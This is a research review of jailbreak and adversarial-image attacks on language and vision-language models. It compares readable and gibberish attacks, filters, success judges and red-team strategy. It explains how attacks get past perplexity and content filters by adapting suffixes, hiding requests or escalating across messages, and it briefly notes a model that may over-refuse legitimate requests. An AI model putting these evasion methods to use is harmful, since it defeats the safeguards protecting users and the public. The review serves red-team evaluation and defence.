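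The criterion for success is fairly loose, however. In the 2025 study, an attack counted as a success if a language model gave the descriptions of the altered and target pictures a similarity score above 0.3. A stricter measure required the description of the altered picture to match every keyword that people had assigned to the target. By that measure, M-Attack's success rate was only 13% on GPT-4o and 3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 2026 version reached 20% on GPT-6 Astra and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, before the extra sources.

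Newer models weren't always more robust. M-Attack's success rate was much lower on the GPT-6 models than on GPT-4o, but much higher on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two studies used different judges, which makes the exact changes unreliable, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain gaps of 55 points.

Reasoning didn't provide much protection either. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 98% of the time on OpenAI's o3, which sometimes detected odd marks in the picture but still gave the false description.

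The attacks' success depended heavily on how much the image could be changed. Halving the limit on changes lowered M-Attack's success rate from 95% to 82% on GPT-4o and from 29% to 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reducing the limit to a quarter lowered the rates to 26% and 1%. In the 2026 study, every attack was weak on the two strongest GPT-6 models at that smallest limit.

Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute the transfer to semantic detail, meaning features that represent particular objects. Some of their evidence suggests that reduced overfitting to the source encoders also contributes. When they matched the whole picture at once, they got the closest match on the source encoders but the lowest success on the targets. Using only one encoder also reduced success considerably. Matching many parts on several encoders could both reduce overfitting and bring out recognisable details, so the experiments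 don't separate the two effects.

AdvDiffVLM, which uses a diffusion model, succeeded at most 2% of the time on each of the three older models. Diffusion attacks had done well against image classifiers, but generating images with a process that makes them look natural evidently isn't enough to fool vision-language models.

M-Attack counts as unconstrained because it limits only the size of the change. The change carries meaning for models, but a person looking at the altered image doesn't see that meaning. This is probably the clearest example of why "semantic" and "human-readable" shouldn't be treated as the same thing.

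### Why mislabelling transfers when jailbreaking doesn't

Refusal may be one reason, because a model has no safety training against calling a cat a dog. But an earlier result suggests it isn't the only one. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024) optimised images to make a model answer "unknown" whatever the user asked. That answer is harmless, so there was usually no refusal to overcome.

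The adversarial images worked across many questions on the same model but rarely transferred to other models. Success was near zero between models with very different designs and about 10% between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which have different language models. The test was strict because it counted only exact answers, and each image came from a single source.

What the attack optimises may therefore matter as much as whether the target has to refuse. Luo and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues both optimised the language model's output, which depends on the source model's connector and language model as well as its encoder. M-Attack optimises only how encoders represent the picture. Any model that describes pictures accurately has to represent a dog differently from a cat, so different models are likely to have this distinction in common. They are much less likely to respond in the same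 way to a pattern that happens to make one language model output "unknown".

### Patterns that become clearer as they transfer better

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, studied a single perturbation that disrupts a model's understanding of almost any picture. They built it on public CLIP encoders and tested it on nine others, then on four vision-language models. If a model scores $s_{\text{clean}}$ on ordinary pictures and $s_{\text{altered}}$ on altered ones, their success rate is

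$$\frac{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{altered}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}.$$

A drop in accuracy from 80% to 20% therefore counts as 75% success. This measures lost performance, not jailbreaking, and any wrong answer counts. The table shows how success changed with the number of encoders available as sources.

| Source encoders | Classification, nine CLIP encoders | Captions, BLIP-2 | Captions, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
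| 1 | 48.4 | 18.9 | 9.4 |
| 16 | 69.2 | 44.8 | 21.0 |
| 32 | 73.6 | 52.9 | 24.2 |
| 64 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 29.6 |

In the caption results, which cover one collection of photographs, the damage carried over from encoders to full vision-language models, though less strongly to LLaVA than to BLIP-2.

The perturbations also became easier for people to interpret as the number of source encoders grew. Many contained shapes like buildings mixed with nonsense lettering, although the researchers hadn't asked for anything recognisable. They report that visual clarity rose with the success rate. Zou and colleagues had noticed something similar in text, where suffixes fitted to more models seemed to have more structure.

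This doesn't show that clarity causes transfer, because adding source encoders could improve both. The researchers also judged clarity by eye. More importantly, the models a pattern fools can associate it with something quite different from what a person sees in it. CLIP encoders linked some of the building-like patterns to unrelated things, such as cheese.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, produced images that people and models seem to interpret the same way. They built each change from layers of different resolutions, from a single block of colour to fine detail. An ordinary attack on CLIP produced something like static, but the layered version, with some random noise and movement during optimisation, produced a picture people could recognise. The optimiser could still have used only the finest layer, so the layers encouraged a natural-looking result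 without requiring one.

Some of these attacks transferred to GPT-4, Gemini Advanced, Claude 3 and Bing's chatbot. One caused a picture of a turtle to be labelled a cannon, and another caused a picture of Stephen Hawking to be labelled a Rick Astley music video. Fort and Lakshminarayanan present this as a counterexample to Schaeffer and colleagues' results. But these are mislabelling attacks, and the two studies are compatible if mislabelling transfers more easily than jailbreaking. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also report only a handful of examples and no success rates.

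Their small comparison of image classifiers bears more directly on readability. Starting from plain grey, they generated pictures of an apple and a girl using their own classifier, which is hard to attack and produces recognisable images. Two other classifiers also recognised the apple. One labelled the girl correctly, and the other labelled her a woman. When they generated pictures using either of those two classifiers, only the classifier used to generate them assigned the intended label.

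With the most readable of these images, it is unclear what counts as fooling the model. In another demonstration, Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered a painting of Isaac Newton until both people and commercial models identified it as Albert Einstein. That image transfers very well, but the answer "Einstein" matches what a person would see, so it is hard to say that the model has been fooled.

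## How much of the difference comes from filters and from how success is measured?

Filters explain much of the practical advantage of readable attacks, but they don't explain the best evidence that these attacks transfer better between models. A perplexity filter blocks almost all ordinary gibberish, though attackers can adapt gibberish to get past a lenient one. Filters based on meaning stop gibberish and many readable attacks about equally well. Results also depend on how success is measured, since scoring the same replies with a different judge can halve an attack's retention.

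A deployed product often checks the prompt before the model receives it and checks the reply before the user does. An attack has to pass both checks and also get the model to comply:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{prompt passes}) \times P(\text{model complies} \mid \text{prompt passes}) \times P(\text{reply passes} \mid \text{model complies}).$$

Zhu and colleagues measured all three stages on Microsoft's Azure version of GPT-3.5, which has built-in filters for harmful prompts and replies. Their rates are cumulative, so dividing each one by the previous rate gives the percentage success rate for that stage.

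| Stage | GCG | AutoDAN-Zhu |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt passes the built-in filter | 90.0 | 79.4 |
| Model complies, if the prompt passes | 18.6 | 83.2 |
| Reply passes, if the model complies | 76.6 | 89.1 |
| All three | 12.8 | 58.9 |

The prompt filter stopped about twice as many readable prompts as gibberish ones. AutoDAN-Zhu's lead on GPT-3.5 therefore came mostly from the model itself.

### Perplexity filters

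A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more ordinary prompts, such as ones with code, typos or unusual names.

The score also depends on how much text the filter averages over. Suppose an attacker attaches a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000 to 180 tokens of ordinary text with a perplexity of 20. The perplexity of the whole message is only about 37, which looks normal. Some filters therefore score short windows of text separately.

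Zhu and colleagues scored only the suffix, which makes gibberish easy to detect. They set the filter's threshold at 884, where it flagged 10% of more than 20,000 real user prompts. On Vicuna-7B, the filter cut GCG's success rate on new requests from 96.4% to 0%. With a mild fluency penalty added to GCG, the rate fell from 86.9% to 21.1%. AutoDAN-Zhu's rate stayed at 88.0%, and the filter would have had to flag more than 90% of normal prompts to push it below 60%.

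This advantage comes from evading the filter. Vicuna was both source and target in that test, and it was still just as vulnerable to GCG's suffixes, but the filter kept them from reaching it. In a transfer test against a filtered product, GCG would also score zero, even if the model behind the filter shared every weakness of the source. A readable attack that succeeded there would show that the two models share a weakness, but its lead over GCG wouldn't show that gibberish exploits fewer shared weaknesses.

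Flagging 10% of normal prompts is also a high price. A service that received a million prompts a day would flag about 100,000 legitimate ones. (Zhu and colleagues suggest sending flagged prompts for further checks instead of blocking them.)

### Gibberish that adapts to the filter

GCG drops to zero only when the attacker ignores the filter. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) tested attackers who account for a filter in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. Their filter scores windows of eight tokens, estimating perplexity from how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in a trillion tokens of text. They chose a lenient threshold that lets through 99.9% of normal text.

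They ran five attacks directly on ten open models, using the same 300 requests and judge. PRS puts a 25-token suffix inside a handwritten template and searches by changing tokens at random. PAIR has a language model rewrite the request in readable text. In the adapted versions, the search accepted only candidates that passed the filter. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
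|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89 | 0 | 82 |
| GCG | 28 | 1 | 24 |
| AutoDAN-Liu | 22 | 16 | 19 |
| PAIR | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| BEAST | 10 | 9 | 10 |

(The paper prints 9 for GCG in the middle column, but the ten rates it lists average about 1.)

The filter stopped both gibberish attacks almost completely until the attacker adapted them, after which they again beat all three more fluent methods. The adapted suffixes still weren't readable, so an attack can evidently pass a perplexity filter without being understandable. On Llama 2, the median perplexity of PRS's suffixes, as scored by Llama 2 itself, fell from about 784,000 to about 56,000, but the paper's printed example is still incoherent.

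When Boreiko and colleagues tightened their perplexity filter to reject 5% of normal text, PRS could not get much above a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B, compared with about 62% under the lenient version. Readable text therefore has an advantage against strict perplexity filters, but a provider using one has to reject many legitimate prompts.

Rejection rates vary by language. When Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests, even the lenient filter, which rejected 0.3% of them in English, rejected 29.0% in German, 37.7% in French and 68.7% in Finnish. It rejected none in Chinese or Korean. They had built the filter from mostly English text.

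### Filters that read meaning

Other filters check whether a prompt or reply is harmful. GCG leaves the harmful request in plain words beside the gibberish, while DrAttack breaks the request up and hides it in harmless-looking text. *SoK* (2025) compares these filters. The table shows the percentage of each attack's prompts that passed each input filter in its tests, with 100 requests per attack and Llama-3-8B as the model behind the filter.

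| Filter | GCG | AutoDAN-Liu | TAP | DrAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 62 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama Guard | 39 | 48 | 46 | 84 |
| Prompt Guard | 8 | 42 | 94 | 94 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 2 | 6 | 50 |
| GuardReasoner | 0 | 1 | 7 | 36 |

These filters shrink the readable attacks' advantage without reversing it. WildGuard and GuardReasoner stopped nearly all of the GCG, AutoDAN-Liu and TAP prompts. Gibberish did no better than readable text against any filter in the table, probably because the filters could detect the plainly worded request beside it. DrAttack, the one readable attack that did well, hides the request. TAP also had an advantage over GCG because it could revise its prompts against the guarded system.

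Some filters, however, let through more gibberish than readable text. GradSafe, which examines the model's gradients, let through 77% of GCG's gibberish prompts but only 4% of AutoDAN-Liu's readable ones. Azure's prompt filter showed the same pattern.

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested requests disguised as code, though not GCG. In attacks on GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation filter caught 10% of the code prompts and 64% of TAP's. This comes closer to a reversal, since the less readable prompts passed more often, but the code also hid the request. OpenAI's o3 model, used as another filter, caught 97% of each.

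Filters can block most attempts at a readable attack. TAP jailbroke Mistral-7B on 98% of requests, but only 8% of its attempts passed Llama Guard's checks on both prompt and reply, and 1% passed o3's checks.

Filters that judge prompts by their meaning also produce false positives. Xin and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, which is a harder test than ordinary traffic. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless requests, o3 flagged 14%, and Prompt Guard flagged all of them. Prompt Guard's high detection rate in that study is therefore little evidence that it can recognise attacks.

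Some attacks that unfold over a conversation still get past filters. *SoK* tested X-Teaming, which adapts over several messages, against Llama-3-8B. The attack succeeded 91% of the time with no filter and at least 85% of the time with 12 of the 13 guardrail set-ups. But when Xin and colleagues tested Crescendo, an earlier attack that escalates gradually, Llama Guard let through only 4% of its conversations with GPT-4o. X-Teaming may have done better because it kept revising its messages against the guarded system.

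### Other differences between the attacks

Even without filters, published comparisons rarely vary readability alone. The most obvious other difference is length, since AutoDAN-Zhu could generate far more than GCG's 20 tokens. But on Vicuna it usually reached its highest success rate within 50 tokens, so it benefited from only part of that extra length. Nobody has shown how much of the gap in success would remain if GCG also had 50 tokens.

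Handwritten starting points can help gibberish attacks as well as fluent ones like AutoDAN-Liu. PRS combines a handwritten template with a gibberish suffix, and it was about three times as successful as GCG in tests by Boreiko and colleagues. The template probably helped, but PRS also searched for up to 100,000 steps, compared with 500 for GCG. When an attack borrows a template, measures of its effort can also miss the work that went into finding that template.

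Success rates also depend on how prompts are selected. In their main experiment, Meade and colleagues averaged results over three suffixes, but when they reran the 2023 test they reported the best of three. Even with a good judge, comparing an average with a best-of-three result is what Chouldechova and colleagues call an apples-to-oranges comparison. Choosing a prompt by its score on the source model is fair if every method gets the same number of candidates, but choosing it by its score on the target means that the attacker has already tested it there.

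The source model's safety training affects how readable the attack is. AutoDAN-Zhu's suffixes had an average perplexity of 12 on Vicuna. On Llama-2-7B, the same settings succeeded on only 11.3% of new requests. Giving the attack more weight raised the success rate to 35.0%, but also raised the perplexity to 769. (GCG succeeded on 11.7%, and results varied widely between runs.) An attack described as "readable" may therefore be much harder to read in a test on Llama 2 than in one on Vicuna.

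Developers may also have defended their models against famous attacks. Meade and colleagues put little weight on their GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results for this reason, and because they didn't know what filters those products used. Blocking a published suffix needn't affect new ones, but training a model on many gibberish suffixes might. Boreiko and colleagues suspect that Llama 3.1 had such training, because even unconstrained attacks on it used more common word pairs than attacks on Llama 2 did. If gibberish fails on a model like that, the cause may be the developer's defence rather than a general weakness of gibberish.

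Reusing old suffixes can make an attack look much weaker than it is, even on an undefended model. Researchers who tried existing GCG suffixes on Vicuna-13B without re-optimising them at first measured a success rate of about 3%, whereas the 2023 work had reported over 95% for GCG on Vicuna. Once the researchers optimised a suffix for the model and each prompt, GCG succeeded about as often as other effective jailbreaks. The 3% is a fair measure only of how well those particular suffixes transferred.

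Finally, some targets answer harmful requests without any attack, as several did in the UltraBreak tests. Subtracting the no-attack rate helps, but it limits how large a gain an attack can show. Pythia answered 84.0% of Zhu and colleagues' test requests without an attack and 95.5% with AutoDAN-Zhu, a gain of 11.5 points out of a possible 16. Dropping every request that the target already answers is a cleaner method.

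### What the judge counts as success

Zhu and colleagues compared their judges' verdicts with human labels. They attached ten AutoDAN-Zhu suffixes to 20 new requests, sent the resulting prompts to three models, and had two of the researchers label all 600 replies. The table shows the success rate according to each judge, in per cent.

| Model | No refusal phrase | GPT-4, short question | GPT-4, detailed instructions | People |
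|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (source) | 97.0 | 80.5 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.0 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 56.8 |
| GPT-4 | 23.5 | 1.0 | 14.5 | 10.5 |

Checking replies for refusal phrases overstated success by 11 to 16 points (the paper's text gives 9 to 15). The error was similar in points for each model, but it mattered far more where success was rare. Measured on the same replies, retention on GPT-4 was 24% by refusal phrases, 12% by the human labels and about 1% when GPT-4 judged them using the short question.

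This check covered only readable attacks, so the size of the error for gibberish is unknown. But even if the whole 16-point error on GPT-3.5 applied to AutoDAN-Zhu and none of it to GCG, AutoDAN-Zhu's transfer rate would still be about three times GCG's. On GPT-4, a similar correction would roughly halve AutoDAN-Zhu's rate, which would still be above GCG's rate of zero. The judge's errors therefore exaggerated AutoDAN-Zhu's advantage in that study but don't fully explain it.

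Angell and colleagues found that weak judges tend to overestimate transfer because they count replies as successes when they neither refuse nor contain anything harmful. They used StrongREJECT, a judge introduced in 2024 that scores how useful a reply is for the harmful purpose, so vague or irrelevant replies score low.

A jailbroken model's reply can look useful and still be wrong. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić and others, 2025) measures how much answer quality a model loses when it is jailbroken, and Angell and colleagues cite it as evidence that the loss is significant. Two attacks with the same success rate could therefore differ greatly in how much they help an attacker. Zhu and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it was on topic and harmful, whether or not it was correct, so their comparison can't show whether readable attacks preserve more quality than gibberish ones.

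Judges can also be too strict. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 replies and found that the original Llama Guard missed 52% of the successful jailbreaks. Meade and colleagues used that judge for their main transfer results, so some of their rates may be too low. The judge is unlikely to explain the lack of transfer to Llama 2, though, because they also found none in a rerun that used refusal phrases instead.

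### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would use one search method and change only how readable the result has to be. Every version would get the same requests, starting text, token limit and amount of computation. Researchers would select the same number of finished prompts from each version by their scores on the source model. People would then rate how readable those prompts are, since perplexity alone can't establish readability.

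Keeping the content the same is the hardest part of comparing readable and unreadable inputs. A search under a stricter fluency limit will usually find a different idea rather than a clearer statement of the same one. Rewriting gibberish as English keeps more of the content, but the result then also depends on the rewriter's skill at jailbreaking. A good study would try both methods and include rewrites of random gibberish to measure the rewriter's contribution.

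It would then try every prompt on every model, with filters off at first. If $T_{ij}$ is the success rate of attacks built on model $i$ and tried on model $j$, the quantity of interest is

$$D_{ij} = T_{ij}^{\text{readable}} - T_{ij}^{\text{gibberish}}.$$

If readability weakens attacks but improves transfer, $D_{ij}$ should be negative when the source and target are the same model and positive when they differ. The full table matters because an average could hide a gain on weakly defended models and a loss on strongly defended ones. The models should include several with thorough safety training. If a judge scores usefulness, researchers should check its scores against human ratings for both readable and unconstrained attacks. They could then switch on one filter at a time and report each one's effect.

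No published study does all of this. Boreiko and colleagues come closest for text. In a side experiment, they built GCG and PRS attacks on Llama-2-7B for 50 requests, changing only the strictness of the perplexity limit, then tried them on several GPT models and large open ones. As the limit tightened, success on Llama-2-7B fell but transfer to most targets stayed high, so retention rose. They think this may be because the constrained search finds weaknesses that generalise better. But the experiment used only one source model, and passing the limit didn't make the text readable.

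Angell and colleagues have the best table, which covers all 380 ordered pairs of their 20 models, but the strategies they compared differ in much more than readability. The translation experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to keeping the content fixed. For images, the nearest equivalent is the UltraBreak test that removed the constraints on the picture and left the rest of the attack unchanged.

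## What should a red team test, given this evidence?

A red team should use both readable attacks and attacks optimised directly on the model being tested, because each finds failures that the other misses. Attacks transferred from other models take little extra effort to include, but a model that resists them may still be easy to attack directly. The right mix depends on whether the team wants to know what outsiders can do, how badly the model can fail, or which weaknesses it shares with other models.

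### Three purposes

To estimate what outsiders can do, a team should give its testers roughly the access that outsiders have. For a commercial chatbot, that means the finished product with its filters on and its weights hidden. Readable attacks suit this test best because they need no gradient and usually pass perplexity filters. Basani and Zhang present readable prompts as a way to simulate real-world adversarial inputs. But outsiders can also download open models and use them to build gibberish suffixes, so the test should include some suffixes transferred from open models.

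To find the worst case for one model, testers need its weights, full knowledge of its filters and freedom to use any input. No single search method reliably finds the strongest attack, and fluent methods sometimes beat GCG even in direct attacks. A worst-case test should therefore use several methods, including some that start from readable prompts. Even then, the result is only a lower bound on how badly the model can fail.

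To learn which weaknesses several models share, a team should try the same attacks, unchanged, on models from different developers. Readable attacks are especially useful because a person can often see what the successful ones have in common. The attacks should include some that have beaten well-defended models, since those transferred best in the public contests. Gibberish suffixes fitted to several models at once are also worth including, because a few transfer very well.

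Passing a test designed for one purpose is little evidence that a model would pass tests designed for others. A model may withstand a month of readable attacks but fail under direct optimisation, withstand optimisation but fail when a person tries a new strategy, or resist attacks developed against competing models but still have weaknesses those models don't share.

### Different tests of the same model

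OpenAI's recent testing shows how far results can diverge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four kinds of jailbreak test on the model together with its safeguards. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.)

| Test | What the testers tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regression testing | Jailbreaks from earlier testing | No material regressions |
| Systematic variation | Altered versions of known attacks | No successful exploits on the benchmark |
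| Automated search | New jailbreak techniques | More jailbreaks that produced help with exploits |
| Four private firms | Expert and automated attacks | No jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria |

A team that tried only known attacks and variations on them would have missed the jailbreaks that the automated search found. The firms found none, but differences in access, effort or criteria could explain why only OpenAI's search succeeded. OpenAI's own attackers could often read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, while the firms got feedback on which safeguards had blocked them. The criteria also took into account how much a jailbreak reduced the model's abilities.

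OpenAI also tested Astra without its safeguards on a fixed set of jailbreaks. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. Attacker models had written these prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so the test measured transfer to Astra, and part of the gap probably reflects which models the attackers had targeted. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, which makes them a good check on whether Astra had merely learned to resist one attacker's style. They don't show what an attacker targeting Astra could do, which OpenAI tests separately with attackers that adapt over a conversation.

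*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that tests with a fixed set of attacks overstate robustness compared with tests in which attackers adapt.

The July release went through similar testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 80 years on a single Nvidia A100 chip. With the best jailbreak, the model solved 10.0% of tasks on a cybersecurity benchmark despite the safeguards, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them.

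The 0% applies only to that one attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Its testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policies, which outsiders can't, so their success is better evidence about the worst case than about what an ordinary attacker would achieve.

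Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute had also found a universal jailbreak for the previous model. The institute has tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May 2025, and OpenAI describes this work as a continuing collaboration that isn't tied to any one launch. This makes sense because safeguards and attacks both keep changing after a release.

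### What a team misses with only one kind of attack

A team that tests only transferred suffixes can mistake failed transfer for robustness. If a team had tested each of the 30 vision-language models that Schaeffer and colleagues attacked using only image jailbreaks built on the other 29, it would have judged nearly all of them robust, although every one was vulnerable to direct attack. Similarly, text suffixes transferred from other models rarely worked on Llama 2, but suffixes built directly on it often did.

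A team that tests only readable prompts can miss failures that direct optimisation would find. In Boreiko and colleagues' unfiltered tests, for example, the strongest gibberish attack succeeded far more often than readable rewriting. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human testers often miss unnatural but very effective inputs. It also notes that people have found some strategies that automated methods don't naturally arrive at, such as spreading an attack over several messages, and that these strategies transfer strongly.

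An invented example shows why splitting a budget usually makes sense. Suppose a model has 20 weaknesses. Only readable testing can find ten of them, only optimisation can find six, and either can find the other four. The team has 100 days. Each day of readable testing or direct optimisation has a 3% chance of finding any particular weakness within its reach, so the chance of finding it within $d$ days is

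$$1 - 0.97^d.$$

Transferred suffixes can find the same weaknesses as direct optimisation, but the chance of this is only 0.1% per day. The table shows the expected number of weaknesses found.

| How the team spends 100 days | Readable only (10) | Optimisation only (6) | Either (4) | Total (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on transferred suffixes | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| All on direct optimisation | 0 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 9.5 |
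| All on readable testing | 9.5 | 0 | 3.8 | 13.3 |
| 60 readable, 40 direct | 8.4 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 16.4 |

The team that uses only transferred suffixes finds one weakness in 20 and might well conclude that the model is robust. A team that moves 40 days from readable testing to direct optimisation misses about one readable weakness it would otherwise have found, but finds about four others, because testers find relatively little in the last days they spend on any one method.

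With these numbers, the best split is about 58 days of readable testing and 42 of optimisation. If the team considers each weakness that only readable testing can find three times as serious as the others, the best split becomes about 76 to 24. If either method could find all 20 weaknesses, any split would find about 19 of them. A real team doesn't know how many weaknesses both methods can find, so it makes sense to start with some of each and then adjust.

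### People and automated attackers

A team also has to choose between human and automated testers, and either can produce readable attacks. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. The data came from Crucible, a public platform where people try to make protected language models reveal secrets or break other rules.

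People who used automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Those who used only automation succeeded 76.9% of the time, and those who combined it with manual work succeeded 63.1% of the time. However, a challenge counted as solved if any attempt worked, and automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones.

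The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automation. People who can write attack scripts may be more skilled or persistent. But someone who can solve a challenge by hand in a few minutes has little reason to automate it, so the automated group may have faced harder challenges. Mulla and colleagues also had to infer which sessions were automated, mainly from their volume, timing and content.

When manual work succeeded, it was much faster than automation, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6. (The paper describes this as 5.2 times faster, although those medians differ by a factor of nearly eight.) The same selection effect makes manual work look quicker than it would be on hard problems. On two challenges, nobody succeeded by hand alone, but about half of those who used automation did.

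A later comparison favours automation much more strongly. *GPT-Red* reports that OpenAI's trained attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 84% of scenarios in an internal copy of the late-2025 contest, while human red-teamers succeeded on 13%. Training that attacker took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, so its low cost per attack doesn't include most of the expense. The report doesn't state how many attempts each side made.

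*AutoRed* (2025) found that machine-written prompts built using smaller models did better on larger models than several human-written sets did. This comparison is weaker evidence because at least one of the human-written sets consists of plain harmful questions rather than jailbreaks.

Other results favour combining human and automated red teaming. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) gave an automated attacker different libraries of tactics. It succeeded 75% of the time with tactics developed by people, 78% with tactics proposed by a model, and 82% with both. (The paper's text gives 86% for the combination.) The AISI results suggest something similar, since AISI's testers still found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI's very large automated search. This shows the value of a separate team with its own methods, but not necessarily an advantage for people over automation, because the testers may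 have used automated tools too.

### What readable failures add to repair

When a readable attack works, the developer has a starting point for repair, because a person can say what the attack seems to exploit. If prompts claiming authority keep working, for example, the developer can write training examples in which such a claim doesn't change the right answer, then check whether new variants still succeed. A gibberish suffix is harder to use this way. The developer can train on thousands of suffixes or filter them out, but can't easily work out which other inputs exploit the same weakness.

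*GPT-Red* describes one such case, in which an early version of the attacker discovered a class of attacks that fake a model's own reasoning. These worked at least 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained several models in between against automated attackers, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from fixing this particular weakness. But naming the weakness let OpenAI track it across releases.

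Readable prompts may also help explain why attacks transfer. Zhu and colleagues say their machine-written prompts appear to exploit the same conflicts and gaps in safety training as human-written jailbreaks, but they didn't test this interpretation.

A prompt may not work for the reason its wording suggests. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama-2-7B 50 times each, with settings that made its replies vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% with about as many tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, but their results are close enough to be worrying. A team that sent 50 role-play prompts and got one success might credit the role-play when repeating the plain request would have worked just as well.

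Small differences in wording can also matter more than an attack's apparent strategy. Mulla and colleagues describe an automated session that failed 613 times, often with readable variations on one idea, before it succeeded. Lin and colleagues found that paraphrasing fluent attacks made most of them stop working on Llama 2, which suggests that their success depended on more than meaning.

A team should test its explanation of why an attack worked. It could write new prompts that use the suspected tactic in different words, along with prompts of similar length and style that leave the tactic out, and give both sets the same number of tries. The explanation gains support if only the prompts with the tactic work. After the team repairs the model, someone who didn't write the training examples should write new variants. The team should also send harmless requests that use the same tactic, to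 check that the model hasn't started refusing everyone who mentions their job, for example.

### What the report should state

Readers need enough detail to tell a robust model from a weak test. The minimum is:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Source | The models on which testers built the attacks, and what access they had |
| Target | The model version, its settings, and which filters were on |
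| Tries | Attempts per request, with success after one try and after all of them |
| Judge | What counts as success, and how often the judge is wrong |
| Baseline | The success rate of the plain request with the same number of tries |
| Spread | The success rate on every target, as well as the average |

The number of tries alone can reverse which attack looks stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which changing a model's sampling settings succeeded 89% of the time and GCG succeeded 31% of the time. The first method could choose from 392 replies per request, while GCG got one. OpenAI avoids this problem in one of its tests of Astra by reporting the chance of at least one successful prompt injection within 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

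A judge's overall accuracy isn't enough either. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the judge recognises a share $t$ of real successes and it wrongly counts a share $f$ of failures as successes, then the expected measured rate is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If $t$ is 90% and $f$ is 30% on the first model, the measured success rate is 60%. If $t$ is 76% and $f$ is 16% on the second, the measured rate is 46%, so the second model looks less vulnerable although the two are equally vulnerable.

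The same problem can arise when a red team compares kinds of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that gibberish suffixes may produce more confused replies, which judges can mistake for successes.

The report should also give the refusal rate on harmless requests. OpenAI notes that some of the higher robustness scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

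It also helps to report how much of the model's ability survives the jailbreak. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on the cybersecurity benchmark under the best universal jailbreak and 83.6% without it. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it is working with industry partners on a common jailbreak rating system, which could make findings from different developers easier to compare.

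## How much of a threat do ordinary users pose?

Ordinary users pose little threat to a model that has strong safeguards on the topic they ask about, because even experts now need hours or days to find a jailbreak there. They pose more of a threat to weakly defended models and topics, where a prompt copied from a forum may work. Much of the danger comes from jailbreaks that skilled people find and share, so it depends on how quickly these spread and how quickly the developer blocks them.

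An ordinary user here is someone who uses a model through a chat window, has little computing power and no access to the model's weights, and may copy prompts from a forum. This definition excludes professional red teams and anyone who can optimise an attack on rented chips, but includes people who use what those experts publish.

### What each kind of attack demands

The entries in this table are rough judgements, since studies of attacks seldom measure all of these costs.

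| Way to attack | Skill | Money | Messages to the target | Risk of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a prompt, readable or not | Almost none | None beyond the account | A few | Low |
| Write a readable prompt | Patience and some experience with chatbots | Little | Tens to thousands | Rises with each failed try |
| Have a language model write prompts | Enough to run a ready-made tool | A little to thousands of dollars | Hundreds or more | High |
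| Optimise gibberish on open models | Programming | Computing time | Few until the end | Low until the end |
| Use an open model without its refusals | Little, if someone else removed them | Hardware or hosting | None | None |

Copying gibberish takes no more skill than copying English, so readability matters more when people invent, share and adapt attacks. Anyone who can write can try to invent a readable prompt, and other people can see what it is meant to do, discuss why it works, and reword it when it stops working. Someone whose gibberish suffix stops working can only look for another.

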